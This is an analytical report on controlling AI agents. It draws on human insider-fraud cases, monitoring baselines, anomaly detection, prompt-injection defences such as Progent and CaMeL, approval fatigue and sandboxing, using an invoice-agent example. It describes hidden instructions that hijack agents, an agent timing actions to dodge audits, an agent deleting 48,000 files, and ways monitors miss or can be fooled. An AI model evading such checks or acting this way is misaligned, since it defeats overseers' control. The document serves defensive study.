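Organisations can miss a signal or see it and do nothing, and the two failures need different remedies. The FBI missed a signal when Hanssen repeatedly searched its case system for his own name and address to find out whether he was under investigation. The system recorded the searches, but nobody reviewed the records. Better monitoring would have helped in this case, because an alert for employees who looked themselves up would have been easy to write, and such searches have few innocent explanations.

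Cummings and colleagues describe another missed signal. An accountant added a fake employee to the payroll of a client, a staffing agency that her supervisor owned, and used it to pay herself for six years. The supervisor discovered the theft only when, while preparing to buy a house, she found that a large amount of cash was missing. Comparing the payroll with the people who actually worked there would probably have revealed the theft in the first month.

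In other cases people had the information and did not use it. A temporary bank worker stole 12 deposit bags over three months. Each time, a customer complained about the missing money, but the bank investigated only after the twelfth complaint. According to ACFE, employers had run background checks on 64% of the fraudsters before hiring them, and 12% of those checks turned up at least one red flag. So in about 8% of all the cases, the employer had evidence of a possible problem and hired the person anyway. Some of those decisions may have been reasonable, since an old debt or minor conviction is weak evidence about how somebody will behave at work.

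Randazzo and colleagues give the clearest explanation of why people fail to act on warnings. A currency trader at an investment bank hid enormous losses for about five years while he seemed to be one of its top earners. Auditors became suspicious, but the trader's supervisor also managed them, and they were told to stop raising concerns in case the trader got frustrated and quit. Better detection software would only have given the same supervisor more reports to dismiss.

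Teixeira's supervisors had less to gain from silence, but they kept the problem to themselves. Colleagues saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022. The next month he asked suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing, and in January 2023 someone again saw him viewing material unrelated to his job. Supervisors warned him and wrote some of this down. The Air Force's inspector general concluded that a full report to security officials could have ended the leaks several months earlier.

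Société Générale's control staff generally followed their procedures and asked about many of the alerts on Kerviel, but they tended not to check whether his explanations were true. When the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank about his trading in November 2007, the bank accepted his account of that as well. Staff noticed and responded to the warning signs, but they relied on the person under suspicion to explain them.

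Seniority probably makes this worse. In ACFE's cases, frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months, those by managers 14 and those by owners or executives 23. Senior people can conceal more, and fewer colleagues can question them.

An agent has no seniority, but it can be valuable to the person who supervises it. If the finance manager's bonus depends on a low number of unmatched invoices, she has the same reason to ignore odd matches as the trader's supervisor had for ignoring odd trades. The company should also send the agent's alerts to somebody outside finance, such as the internal auditor, and give that person the power to suspend the agent. The company can do this without improving detection, and it would matter even if detection were already very good.

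### What the collections leave out

These studies include only insiders who were caught. The best-hidden frauds probably also last the longest, and if so, ACFE's median duration of 12 months is too low for fraud as a whole. The same gap affects the figures on method, since insiders who use ordinary commands and leave records that look in order may be even more common among those who escape.

Case collections also mostly leave out attempts that a boundary stopped, which makes boundaries look less effective than they are. Suppose 100 employees try to steal from their companies in a year. Access limits stop 60 of them before any money moves, and the companies eventually catch 30 of the other 40. A researcher who collected those 30 cases would find that every culprit had got past the access limits, even though the limits had stopped most of the attempts. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge this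 problem with their figure for software, because software may have prevented other frauds or caught them so early that they never reached the police.

Successful monitoring can also go unrecorded. A manager who notices that a clerk is in financial trouble, moves her to another job and offers her help may have prevented a theft, but nobody will record that. These collections therefore can't show which tradition prevents more harm overall, though they are much more useful for learning how controls fail.

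The recorded cases are not a random sample. Organisations often don't report incidents because they want to avoid bad publicity, and prosecutors are more likely to take large and provable cases. The two earlier Secret Service studies include only incidents from 1996 to 2002, when workplaces had far less monitoring software. ACFE's data is current, but it comes from members who chose to respond, and 43% of the cases it sorts by region come from the United States and Canada. The six cases in the table are even less representative, because they became famous for the great damage they caused.

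Hindsight particularly affects the warning signs, because an investigator who already knows that someone stole will look for clues in his behaviour and remember them as more striking than they seemed at the time. Cummings and colleagues also had no comparison group. They explain that it is difficult to find separate samples of people with the same risk factors who did and did not offend, so they looked for patterns among offenders alone. ACFE's 84% likewise measures how many fraudsters showed a red flag, not how many honest employees did. Plenty of honest people argue with colleagues or have money troubles, so a programme that investigated them all would raise many false alarms.

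This objection applies to some of the warnings in the six cases more than others. A reprimand after a workplace dispute was poor evidence that Snowden would leak anything, since thousands of employees receive one and never leak. Manning's outbursts might have justified taking her off sensitive work for her own sake, but they did not point to a leak. Several sightings of Teixeira reading or taking notes on secrets he had no need to see were strong evidence at the time, as was an exchange's letter about a trader's unusual positions. These stronger warnings concerned how people used their access, while the weaker ones concerned their mood or relations with colleagues.

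These collections also include few honest errors, because they all concern deliberate offences. A clerk who pays the wrong account by mistake does not become an ACFE case. Agents make many mistakes, so a company that based its controls only on the fraud figures would overlook one of its most likely problems.

### Findings that depend on human motives

Many warning signs point to a motive. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the sabotage incidents, and a specific event or series of events, such as a dismissal or demotion, triggered 92% of them. Financial gain motivated 81% of the insiders in the banking study. Rowe's *Fraud 'red flags' and losses* lists financial troubles and living beyond one's means among the signs fraud examiners look for. ACFE adds a refusal to take holidays, which may mean that the employee can't risk letting a colleague cover the work.

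These signs tell a company little about an agent, which has no debts or grudges. The holiday rule does have a useful counterpart for agents, because it exists to let someone else see the work. The company could take the agent off a random sample of suppliers each month, have a person match those suppliers' invoices from scratch, and compare the results.

The timing of human offences may not carry over to agents either. Cummings and colleagues found that insiders worked for an average of more than five years before they began to steal. In that time a person can run into debt, lose a promotion or learn where the controls are weak. An agent can go wrong on its first day, or on the day its model changes. Even among people, long service was little protection against fraud. ACFE found the highest median losses among fraudsters who had been with their employer for more than ten years.

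Some of the insiders planned around the controls. One told Randazzo and colleagues that he knew audits were most likely at the end of a month, quarter or year, and timed his activity to avoid them. An agent with a goal that conflicts with the audit might do the same if it can read the audit calendar in the accounts mailbox, though an agent that is just bad at matching invoices has no reason to. Unannounced checks would therefore make sense for agents as well as people, and they cost little more than scheduled ones.

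The findings about access and about harm to outsiders apply best to AI agents. A credit-union employee and an agent that can both edit credit reports can do the same damage with the same commands, whatever their reasons. An unpaid supplier will complain whether a dishonest clerk or a confused agent withheld the money, so the company can still expect tips from customers and vendors. It may receive fewer from its own staff, who produced more than half of the tips in ACFE's cases. Employees often become suspicious because they work beside someone and notice a new car or a locked drawer. The finance team will see only the agent's results, and may not look at those often if the agent handles invoices from start to finish.

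## Can monitoring tell harmful behaviour from normal work?

If the finance team sees little of the agent's daily work, software will have to detect more of the problems. It has done this poorly with people, since automated monitoring was the first to detect only 3% of the frauds in ACFE's data. But an agent can leave a complete record and may do the same job all day, so its normal behaviour should in principle be easier to describe than a clerk's.

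### How to build a behavioural baseline

An analyst first chooses features, which are quantities that software can calculate from the logs. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) defined more than 100 features for office workers, such as the number of attachments a person emailed in a day. For the invoice agent, useful features might include the number of its mailbox searches, the number of its refused requests, and the share of invoices it matched to an order without a delivery note.

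Next, the analyst uses data from past days to estimate the normal range of each feature. If μ is the average and σ the standard deviation, a new value x gets the score z = (x − μ)/σ. Suppose the agent handles 100 invoices a day and has averaged 130 mailbox searches a day, with a standard deviation of 12. On a day with 172 searches, z = (172 − 130)/12 = 3.5. If the company's alert threshold is 3, the agent's owner gets an alert.

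The extra searches may only reflect month-end work, so analysts also compare an actor with its peers. Senator and colleagues compared each person's day with that person's other days, with everyone else's activity on the same day, and with the activity of a smaller group. Comparing people on the same day cancels out changes that affect the whole company, but on the study's data, ranking each day against the same person's other days worked best. The invoice agent also has few natural peers, because clerks work at a different pace and other copies of the agent may share its faults.

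*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate comparison, which Google has used since 2018 to look for insider threats. The system represents an employee by the people she works with, and a file by the people who have opened it before. It ranks each access by the ratio P(a, c)/(P(a)P(c)), where a is the access and c is the employee's working context. A low ratio means the two occur together less often than they would by chance. The system therefore treats it as normal for an engineer to open an obscure design document for her own project, but not for an accountant to open the same document.

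The threshold determines how many false alarms people have to deal with. If a feature followed a bell curve, z would exceed 3 by chance on about 0.135% of days. With 20 independent features, the invoice agent would cause a false alarm on about 2.7% of days (1 − 0.99865²⁰), or one every 37 days. Real activity usually has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but means missing more harm. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitoring system for teams of agents, leaves the choice of threshold to the user.

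Whether the analyst detects a change also depends on the counting period. Suppose the agent normally matches 2% of invoices without a delivery note, and this rises to 4%. In a day of 100 invoices, that is four such matches instead of two, and z is only 1.4. In a week of 500, it is 20 instead of 10, and z is 3.2. A daily check would usually miss the change. A weekly check would probably find it, but by then the agent would have made about ten extra doubtful matches.

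### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, 10 of whom are doing harm, and its monitoring software flags 90% of the harmful staff and 1% of the rest. It will flag 9 harmful staff and about 100 innocent ones, so only about 8% of its alerts will be right.

The share of alerts that are correct is pd/(pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the base rate (the share of people who are harmful), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers at a time.

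| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| The software detects all harmful staff | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 of the staff are harmful | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Perfect detection would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would raise it to almost half. These figures assume that the software tests each person once. If it tested everyone daily with the same false-alarm rate, it would produce about 100 false alerts a day. Testing single events is harder still. Kantchelian and colleagues calculate that a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on 10 million events a day would produce 10,000 false alerts daily, and they expect analysts would soon ignore them.

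False alerts are more manageable for the invoice agent. If it makes 10 bad matches among 2,000 invoices a month, software with the original rates would produce 9 true alerts and 20 false ones. At ten minutes each, someone could check them in about five hours. The company can also focus on runs where harm is more common. Jha and colleagues' agents rarely behaved unsafely unless they had encountered a fault, so if the ledger times out only a few times a month, someone could read the log of every run in which that happened.

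### What changes with copies of one model

If the organisation replaced its 10,000 staff with 10,000 copies of one agent, a fault in the model or its instructions could affect every copy, whereas people mostly go wrong separately. If each new version had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a fault, the expected number of harmful copies would still be 10, but the actual number would be either 10,000 or none. The same monitoring software would produce about 100 alerts for a sound version and 9,000 for a faulty one, so the change would be obvious before anyone had checked each alert. The cause might be harmless, such as a new invoice format that triggers false alerts, but a single investigation could establish the cause for all the copies.

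This advantage depends on whether the software can detect the fault. Suppose it has a 1% chance of catching the fault in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of catching it at least once in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.9%. Even then, the software would miss an average of 99 harmful runs before catching one. But if it misses the fault in every run for the same reason, perhaps because the log doesn't record whether the goods arrived, more runs won't make it any more likely to catch the fault.

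Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Let q be the chance that the software can detect this kind of fault at all, and r the chance that it catches the fault in a given run if it can. The chance of catching the fault at least once in n runs is q(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ), which never rises above q. With q = 0.5 and r = 0.02, the chance is still 1% in one run, but only 50% over 1,000 runs.

Comparing an agent with its peers can hide a fault they share. Google's system discards an unusual event if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, because they probably had a common business reason. Kantchelian and colleagues justify this by assuming that it is much harder to compromise several people than one. That is reasonable for employees, but copies of an agent with the same fault might all do the same unusual thing at once. The researchers did not test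 their filter on agents. A company with many copies should also check their work against something outside the group, such as the warehouse's delivery records.

### Trials of insider detection

The 2013 trial by Senator and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but few later trials have used such detailed records of real work. The researchers had two months of computer activity from about 5,500 people at an unnamed company, or about 5.5 million actions a day. An independent team added invented insiders, based on known cases, to the records without telling the researchers beforehand what these insiders would do. The harmful activity made up about 0.08% of user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day).

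Their best method reached an AUC of 0.979, meaning it would rank a random harmful user-day above a random ordinary one almost 98% of the time. But analysts can read only the top of the list. In September, which had 98 harmful user-days, the same method had an AUC of 0.970 but placed only two of them in its top 50. A detector built around a ringleader who recruits colleagues to steal designs had an AUC of only 0.806 but placed nine there, so it would have been more useful to analysts with time for 50 cases. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* reports a later trial in which researchers combined several methods and ran them on 16 months of real activity with inserted cases. They detected a wide variety of cases without knowing in advance which were present.

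Google's trial was more realistic because real employees carried out the simulated attacks. Fifteen volunteers spent two weeks using their own accounts to look for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for the company's next device. If analysts had examined ten people a day, out of more than 100,000, the system would have found three or four of the 15 volunteers. Roughly 97% of the 140 or so examinations would have been of people who were not part of the exercise. The calculation assumes that analysts recognise every attacker they examine.

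Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect an employee who misuses sensitive files that are relevant to her own job. The system might have flagged Teixeira's reading, but probably not much of Hanssen's. So this kind of monitoring works best on people whose access is broader than their job requires, and tighter permissions would often have stopped those people too.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared several methods in a simulated company with 200 people and 23 software services. The simulation produced about 415,000 log events a day and included 26 types of attack, some by insiders and some through stolen accounts or malicious programs. The last column of the table assumes that analysts can tolerate ten false alarms a day.

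| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns of known attacks | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Behavioural baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Rules adjusted to the company's normal activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Adjusted rules and baselines, combined for each account or device | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| The same, with risk also spreading to linked accounts and devices | 71% | 19 | 71% |

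The combined methods add up weak evidence. Each account has a risk r, and a new signal of weight w changes it to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Two signals of weight 0.5 give a risk of 0.75, just above the alert threshold of 0.7. A signal counts for less if its rule fires often. Its weight is w = s/(1 + f/10), where s is the signal's score and f is the number of times a day the rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if the rule fires once a day, but only 0.07 if it fires 100 times.

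These are best-case results, because every simulated system kept logs and the software could easily link them. The best method in the table detected 97% of attacks of the earlier types, but 30% of attacks of ten types that Canale wrote after adjusting the rules. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the baselines flagged 32,000 new combinations of user and machine a day. Canale's methods found the simulated attackers within the allowed number of false alarms only once.

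Canale also had language models sort the alerts. They closed about 90% of the false ones, but they also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the earlier stage had detected. Letting fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and giving a model only the rest worked better. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The model dismissed none of the detected attacks in three simulations, but it dismissed four in three later ones.

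### Whether agents have a stable normal

Kantchelian and colleagues point out that Google's method can't be applied directly to AI agents, because it describes people by their meetings, code reviews and managers. An agent's baseline has to come from its tasks and tools, and there is some evidence that these form regular patterns. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which the set of reliable tools changed without warning. The agents settled into a few recurring routines, which differed between agents.

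The pattern is more useful when the agent's job is narrow. A general office assistant may compare contracts on Monday and book flights on Tuesday. If its daily mailbox searches averaged 130 with a standard deviation of 60, a day with 172 searches would score only 0.7. The invoice agent's work varies less from day to day, though a new group of suppliers could still change its baseline.

A change of model is a bigger problem. Google's researchers found that a detector for employees trained on year-old data worked almost as well as one trained on recent data, despite the reorganisations in between. An agent's behaviour can change overnight when its model changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several examples. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.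 Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Both tests used the same model name, which the provider can redirect to a newer version.

A model's behaviour may change even under a dated version name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that appeared in all eight runs of an experiment in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. The researchers concluded that the provider had silently updated the model. This is one case, and a change in the software that runs the model might also explain it. Either way, a baseline from May would have been out of date by June.

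*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that an organisation suspend an agent when its model changes, discard the old baseline, and reinstate the agent only after new tests. For the invoice agent, this could be done quickly. At ten seconds per invoice, the new version could process a copy of last month's 2,000 invoices in under six hours, giving the company a new baseline before the agent prepared a real payment. To catch unannounced model changes, the company could also run the same 50 test invoices every morning.

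A fresh baseline doesn't help if the agent was faulty from the start. If it has matched 4% of invoices to the wrong orders since its first day, the monitoring software will treat 4% as normal and raise an alert only if the figure changes. Employees who steal have usually done years of honest work first, so their baselines may be cleaner. Kantchelian and colleagues tested the effect of harmful activity in the baseline by adding the simulated attacks to their system's training data as if they were ordinary work. With up to four copies of each attack event, the system still ranked some attacks among the most suspicious 0.001% of events, but with 256 copies it did worse than chance.

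To find this kind of fault, the company has to compare the agent's work with the right answers rather than with its past work. If 4% of the matches are wrong, a person who checks 75 random invoices has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong match (1 − 0.96⁷⁵).

### Detecting anomalies in agents' logs

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a system that learns how an agent normally uses its tools and blocks actions that don't fit. It records where each value in an action came from, such as the user's request, a trusted database or a stranger's email. It then checks each action in up to three stages:

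1. A classifier trained on earlier runs estimates the probability that the action is malicious. Below 0.33 the system allows the action, and at 0.66 or above it blocks it.
2. For actions in between, the system checks whether sensitive values, such as account numbers, have appeared in earlier legitimate runs and come from trusted sources. If so, it allows the action.
3. A language model compares any remaining action with what the user asked for, and decides.

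The researchers tested the system on 5,380 recorded runs by seven kinds of agent, including 2,081 in which hidden instructions had hijacked the agent. It blocked 96.8% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 3.6% of the ordinary runs. For a banking agent, the kind most similar to the invoice agent, the figures were 98.7% and 2.1%.

The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar tasks from other collections. It still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of ordinary runs, so it would have stopped more than a third of legitimate work. The better figures in the paper's abstract, 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of ordinary runs allowed, come from a version that the researchers fitted and tested on the same runs. The classifier also learned from labelled attacks, which a company with a new agent may not have.

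If outsiders hijacked two of the invoice agent's 2,000 runs in a month, a system with the banking agent's rates would probably block both, along with about 42 legitimate runs. Because hijacked runs are so rare in this example, fewer than 5% of the blocks would be right. The system may still be worthwhile, since someone could check 44 invoices in a few hours, but some honest suppliers would wait longer for their money. Sequeira and colleagues also acknowledge that the system won't reliably stop a convincing forged invoice. A fixed list of suppliers' bank accounts is a better control against forged invoices.

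In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, compared behavioural baselines with a check against the assigned task. The baselines used the agent's choice of tools, the variety of values it entered and the timing of its actions. For the task check, a language model reads the user's request before the agent starts and lists the tools and values the job should need. Ordinary software then flags any action outside the list. In the table, every method wrongly flags 5% of ordinary actions.

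| What went wrong | Harmful actions caught by behavioural baselines | Harmful actions caught by the task check |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions hijacked the agent | 7–12% | 76% |
| Another person took over the session | 12–24% | 5% |
| The user's behaviour gradually changed | 9–15% | 5% |

The baselines scored a moving window of 20 actions, so one or two bad actions would have had little effect on the score. The task check did no better than chance when another person took over, because that person's requests defined a new task and the agent's actions fitted it. A false-alarm rate of 5% is high in practice, because the simulated sessions averaged about 51 actions and a typical one would produce two or three false alarms.

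Shavit built these sessions from recordings of an older model, GPT-4o. In a small trial with a newer one, GPT-5.2, the same kind of hidden instruction failed in all 20 attempts. Fewer successful attacks would be good for companies, but they would also lower the base rate, so a smaller share of alerts would be right if the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

Other researchers have looked for mistakes as well as attacks. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose language models struggled to tell faulty runs from normal ones, while a model trained for the task did better. The faulty runs were altered copies of good ones, so real faults may look different. *TraceAegis* (2025) had more success by identifying steps that stay the same from run to run and checking that each meets set conditions. These methods may have to keep improving as agents change, since *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*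 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Agent-Sentry and Shavit's tests covered hijacked agents and changes of user, but not an agent that pursues the wrong goal on its own. When the invoice agent matches the doubtful £2,300 invoice from the earlier example, it uses the right tools on the right supplier, so a task check would probably pass it. A weekly comparison with the warehouse's delivery records would be more likely to find the problem, but by then the agent might have prepared several more such payments.

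## Can isolation work when the job needs broad access?

Each of those extra payments would also pass every check at the gateway, as would a simpler mistake, such as paying the wrong supplier. Suppose the company has one unpaid order with Harlow Packaging and one with Harlow Print, each for £1,950. An invoice arrives from Harlow Print, but the model sends the gateway a request to pay Harlow Packaging. The gateway prepares the payment because the supplier is on the list, the order is unpaid, the amounts match and the sum is under £10,000.

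The main objection to isolation is that a boundary can't stop harm an agent does with access its task requires. A policy can allow every action the job may call for and block every harmful action only if no action falls into both groups. But paying Harlow Packaging £1,950 is part of the job if Harlow Packaging sent the invoice and harmful if Harlow Print did, and the gateway receives the same request either way.

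The company could give the gateway more facts to check. For example, separate software might read the tax number on each invoice and compare it with the supplier list, which would catch this mistake. But each such rule moves part of the matching from the model into ordinary software, and the company bought the agent because it couldn't write all of that software itself.

The problem grows with the agent's access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. A year earlier, Anthropic would have rejected that level of access without considering it.

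### Why one policy does not fit every task

A payroll program needs the same files every month, so an engineer can write its access policy once. An agent receives its job in plain language and may not find out what the job involves until after it has started.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to do whatever a colleague's email says. At first the agent only needs to find that email. In it, the colleague asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent now needs to read more emails and write to Slack. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The colleague's request and the hidden instruction both reach the agent as email text, and both require permissions it didn't have at the start. A policy broad enough for every task would let the agent forward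 the inbox, but one written for the first step would block the summary.

Requests in plain language also leave limits unstated. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An engineer couldn't have settled this with a fixed rule, because some users do want the shared branches deleted.

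### Writing a policy for each task

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, creates a new policy for every request:

1. Before the agent reads any outside data, a language model turns the user's request into rules. Each rule names a tool and the values the agent may enter in it.
2. Ordinary software checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows.
3. When a tool returns a result, the language model may propose a revised policy.
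4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. If the new one allows nothing extra, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval.

The solver accepts a revised policy automatically only if every tool call it allows is already allowed by the current policy. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow between approvals, even if a hidden instruction has fooled the model that writes the policies. In the Slack example, a revision that limits messages to the user's own account would take effect at once, but one that lets the agent send email would need approval.

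Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with hidden instructions planted in the data. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent remained about as useful. The first policy, based on the user's request, provided most of the protection, reducing the success rate to 2.5% on its own. Only 6% of revisions needed approval. In the main test, approval was automatic, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed these revisions instead, no attack succeeded.

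*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often fail to write. It adds that hostile text in a tool's result may cause the update step to loosen the rules. The solver flags any such loosening as a request for more access, so the protection depends on whether the company has a person review these requests or refuses them all automatically. In the Progent tests, automatic refusal gave the best security of the settings without a human reviewer, but it would also block the Slack summary. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs, such as one that tricks an agent into preferring the attacker's product among several valid choices. The Harlow payment is the same kind of failure, since it also stayed within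 the permissions the task needed, but no attacker was involved.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, the research design mentioned earlier, keeps outside text away from the model that plans the work. One model sees the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside data and supplies values such as a name or a summary. If the invoice agent worked this way, hidden text in an attachment couldn't add a step that emails the supplier list to a stranger, but it could still affect which supplier the second model names.

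Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent assigns work to others. Across five models, it reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop is partly because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any results.

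The few attacks that still worked all relied on one agent passing untrusted text to another as part of an instruction. When the researchers made agents send instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded, and task completion fell by a further 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test even without CaMeL, so CaMeL made that model less useful with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might succeed.

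*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a larger loss on newly generated test cases. CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, the best result of the defences tested, but scored only 27.5% for usefulness. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter out hidden instructions, let 7.5% of attacks through and scored 90% for usefulness. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the two defences may differ by just two attacks. A company whose agent only summarises documents might reasonably choose PromptArmor. If the agent can move money, CaMeL's stricter design is easier to justify, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets past the filter.

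Progent and CaMeL both work best with tools that have distinct names and values. But many programming agents work mostly through the command line, where a single command can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted both designs to an agent of this kind and found that neither measurably reduced successful attacks on any of five models. The table compares these results with the others.

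| Defence and test | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| CaMeL in systems of several agents, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer tasks completed, on a separate test |
| CaMeL on newly generated cases | 17.5% | 2.5% | Score of 27.5% |
| CaMeL-style control on the command line, five models | 6.5% to 55.5% | 9.2% to 55.2% | From 1.4 points higher to 22.5 points lower |
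| Progent adapted to the command line, five models | 6.5% to 55.5% | 27.1% to 63.5% | 64–75% lower on three of the four models measured |

Nguyen and colleagues say the last two results apply only to their own adaptations, and their version of CaMeL kept only part of the original design. The scoring may also understate the protection. A language model judged each run and was told to count an agent as compromised once it adopted a hidden instruction, so the controls may have blocked some of the attacks scored as successful. The loss of usefulness is harder to dismiss. These designs look practical for an agent with a dozen well-defined tools, but much less so for one with a command line and an open-ended task.

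### Information-flow rules and the cost of asking

Information-flow rules, which track where data came from and where it may go, have also seemed to make agents less useful. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite earlier tests in which such rules reduced task completion by up to 30%. They argue that those comparisons were unfair because the undefended agent acted freely, whereas a careful company would make it ask a person before every consequential action.

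Kolluri and colleagues counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent could finish without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to request approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks on its own. FIDES, an agent with information-flow rules, finished 50.1% because it had to ask only about actions that the rules couldn't clear. When people were available to approve those actions, the rules reduced the number of approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

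A third agent, Prudentia, also knew the rules and could take them into account when planning. It finished 59.1% of tasks unaided, which is some evidence against the O'Reilly writer's advice to hide the rules from agents. But Prudentia had other new features. For example, it could ask the user to vouch for an email containing ten instructions, where another agent might have needed ten separate approvals.

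The invoice agent would gain less. Every invoice comes from outside the company, so a strict rule would send every payment to a person. Someone in finance could vouch for each invoice instead, but the rules would offer no protection if the model confused the two Harlows. Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow rules don't protect against a model's misreadings.

### How people respond to approval prompts

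Most of these designs send the hard cases to a person, but the evidence suggests that people approve nearly every request. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts by one Anthropic count. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

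A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but that wouldn't explain why they refused less often later in a session.

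People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some may simply have preferred a different plan, but the gap is a reason to ask people fewer, broader questions.

Isolation can reduce how often an agent has to ask for permission. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks network access by default, and found that it cut permission prompts by 84%. At that rate, someone who would have seen 50 prompts would see eight, and the tester study suggests that people would read those eight more carefully than the last eight of 50.

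Anthropic has since replaced most of the remaining prompts with a classifier, a model that judges each risky action before it runs. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic found that when the classifier missed an action, it had usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. An ambiguous request such as "clean up" can mislead the classifier as well as the agent.

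Such a classifier combines the two traditions. Like a gateway, it acts before any harm is done, but it relies on judgement and is sometimes wrong, like an analyst. The figures come from the company that sells the product, which still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Separate sandboxes, limits and undoing mistakes

A company can also give each tool its own sandbox, much as Sandlock separates reading documents from using the network. This works only if the sandboxes cover every tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox for commands doesn't restrict its file tools or add-on services, which run directly on the user's machine. Anthropic also warns that an agent with any network access can still leak whatever data it can read.

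Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran inside a virtual machine, and customers' security teams found that their monitoring software couldn't track what happened inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A company that wants both isolation and monitoring has to plan the logging when it designs the boundary.

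Limits on how much an agent can do reduce harm even when no one has recognized the harm. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or nearly 480 a second. A rule that paused the agent after 100 deletions would have stopped it almost immediately.

The best limits apply to actions that are both risky and rare. The invoice agent handles 100 invoices a day, so a cap on its total payments would have to allow 100. But it normally matches only two of those without a delivery note. If the gateway allowed five such payments a day and sent the rest to a person, wrong matches of this kind could cost at most £250,000 in a five-day week (5 × 5 × £10,000). Without that cap, the maximum would be £5 million if the agent matched every invoice this way.

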